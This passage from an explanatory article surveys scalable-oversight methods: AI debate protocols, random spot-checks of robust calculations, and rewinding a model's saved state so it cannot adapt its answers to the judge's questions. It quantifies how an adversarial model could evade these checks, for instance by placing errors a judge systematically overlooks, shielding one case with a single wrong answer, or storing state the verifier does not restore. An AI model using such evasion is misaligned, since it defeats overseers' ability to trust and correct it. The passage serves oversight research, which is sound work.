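*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt at training such a pair of models. Guan and Hou used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its prover barely changed, and in a sample debate from a larger model the subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can achieve. But small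 models and shallow debates could also explain it, and the experiment did not test obfuscated arguments.

### Choosing a piece at random

The 2025 version of the theory defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents this protocol, in which the prover states the answer to every subclaim. The opponent can then either pick a subclaim at random for the next round or show that the result is too sensitive to single errors, in which case the prover loses.

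If the prover marks two thirds of the studies as favourable but the claimed majority is false, at least a quarter of the studies marked favourable are not. A random pick among them finds a false answer at least one time in four. If the prover marks only 50 of 99 studies as favourable, one wrong answer is enough to change the result, and the chance of finding it can fall to one in 50. In general the chance is at least $1/\rho$, and the opponent only needs to understand how the subanswers combine, not which of them are wrong.

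These chances multiply from level to level. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 70 debates catch it with a probability of about two thirds. An argument with 99 subclaims per split would have 970,299 pieces at that depth. But this doesn't help with the 1,024 logical statements, because each split into two has $\rho = 2$, and ten levels give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the judge questions and has no access to how the judge reaches a verdict.

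### How many answers to check

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, ask whether a judge can manage without an opposing model. They call a calculation *robust* if its result stays the same when a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the subanswers are wrong. A false result then requires more wrong answers than that, and random checks can find one. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the chance that $t$ checks miss them all is about

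$$(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

Suppose a task has 1,000 subanswers. If at least 5% of them must be wrong to make the result false, a judge who checks 22 at random has just over a two-thirds chance of finding an error in a false result ($1 - 0.95^{22} \approx 0.68$). Checking 90 raises the chance to over 99%. But if a single wrong subanswer can make the result false, the judge has to check 667 for a two-thirds chance and 990 for a 99% chance.

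These figures assume a judge who recognises every wrong answer. A judge who overlooks half of them at random needs 44 checks instead of 22. If the judge always overlooks a certain kind of error, more checks won't catch it, and an adversarial decomposer will favour errors of that kind.

The judge must also decide how to handle honest mistakes. If an honest solver gets 2% of its answers wrong, 22 checks will find at least one mistake about 36% of the time. A judge that rejects the result at the first mistake would therefore reject many good results. Reliably distinguishing a 2% error rate from a 5% one takes several hundred checks.

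Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This works against random mistakes but not necessarily against a decomposer that chooses where to put the errors. Suppose the solver reads each of the 200 contracts five times and takes the majority answer. Hiding one breach then requires three wrong readings out of 1,000 (0.3%), compared with one out of 200 (0.5%) if the solver reads each contract once. For a two-thirds chance of finding a wrong reading, the lawyer would need to check about 307 readings instead of 134.

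### Rewinding the model

Random checks work only if the model commits to all its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. Otherwise it could adjust each answer to fit the questions so far. Sending every answer in advance would prevent this, but the full record may be too long for the judge's software to read. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on a developer's ability to save an AI model's state and restore it later.

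Their method uses a *verifier*, a program that can put questions to the judge. It works roughly as follows:

1. The model carries out the calculation and records every subanswer and every step that combines them. It encodes the record so that two different records differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the model's state.
3. The verifier asks for one small part of the encoded record, restores the saved state, and asks for another.
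4. From these parts, it checks that the recorded steps lead to the claimed result.
5. It picks some subanswers at random and compares them with the judge's own answers.

After each restoration, the model has no memory of the earlier questions, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question. It can therefore do no better than a model that wrote down the whole record in advance. The number of questions to the judge is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however long the calculation is. Unlike debate, the method does not need one of two models to be truthful, and it works even against a model with unlimited computing power. But it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. Barnes and Christiano proposed a similar idea in 2020, which was to question a saved copy of a debater that had no access to the rest of the debate.

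Guan and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to test how many answers a verifier needs from a judge. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels at a time and was right on 59.4% of such views. The calculation being checked asked the judge about many random views of one image and took a majority vote on whether it showed a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to $2^{26}$ (about 67 million), but the verifier needed a median of only about 76 answers from the judge. The chance of accepting a false result was at most one in a trillion.

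The number of checks stayed low because changing the outcome of a vote would typically have required changing about 30% of the answers. By the same formula, a task where changing 5% of the answers was enough would need about 555 checks for the same level of certainty, and one where 0.1% was enough would need about 28,400. The researchers had also selected 50 images with clear majorities, and they point out that for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many views itself, without the model's help. The experiment therefore shows that the method needs few checks when a calculation is robust, but it doesn't show that difficult tasks are robust.

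### Who chooses the calculation

In the rewinding method, the verifier knows in advance which calculation the model should carry out. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, but only according to rules written beforehand. A trained decomposer invents its own subtasks and its own way of combining them. If it also supplied the rules, the verifier could confirm that the model had followed them, but not that following them answered the original question. For example, if the decomposer left out the suppliers' names, the final list could be wrong even though all 200 answers were correct and passed every check.

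Li and colleagues' protocol comes closer to what a trained decomposer does. The prover can invent subclaims as the debate proceeds, and only the rule for combining answers, such as a majority vote, is fixed. But at every level, a person must be able to see that correct subanswers would give a correct answer to the larger question. This requirement protects against misleading splits, but it also excludes valid splits that people cannot verify, and a main reason for training a decomposer was to find splits that people would not think of.

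### Which tasks are robust

Robustness depends on the question and on how close the answer is, even when the evidence is the same 200 contracts:

| Question | The model's answer | Wrong answers needed for a false result | Checks for a two-thirds chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least 150 contracts have a confidentiality clause? | Yes, 180 do | 31 of 180 | 6 |
| The same question | Yes, 151 do | 2 of 151 | 64 |
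| Does each contract, taken alone, obey the payment rule? | Yes | 1 of 200 | 134 |
| Do all the suppliers have different owners? | Yes | 1 of 19,900 pairs | 13,267 |

Averages, clear majorities and conclusions with a lot of independent support are robust. Claims that something never happens are usually not robust, and they include many of the claims a supervisor would most want to check, such as that a program has no security hole or that a model never hides its objectives. Mathematical proofs are not robust either, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for precise claims and debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

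Conclusions from many pieces of evidence can also look more robust than they are. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers on scheming that all rely on the same false assumption. A judge would notice the problem at the first check if they knew the assumption was false, but would approve all ten papers if they shared it.

Researchers disagree about how much this restricts the method. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions cannot rest on arguments that are small or robust enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect $\rho$ to be small in areas such as empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, but they list the question of when real debates are stable as an open problem. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any argument that relies on imprecise judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. That is a good reason for caution,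 but it doesn't give the supervisor another way to decide.

Sometimes the supervisor can ask a weaker question instead. If 59 randomly chosen contracts all obey the payment rule, the lawyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the contracts break it on their own. This may be enough for a report on the company's general practice, but it gives little protection if the decomposer is shielding one supplier, because that may take only one wrong answer.
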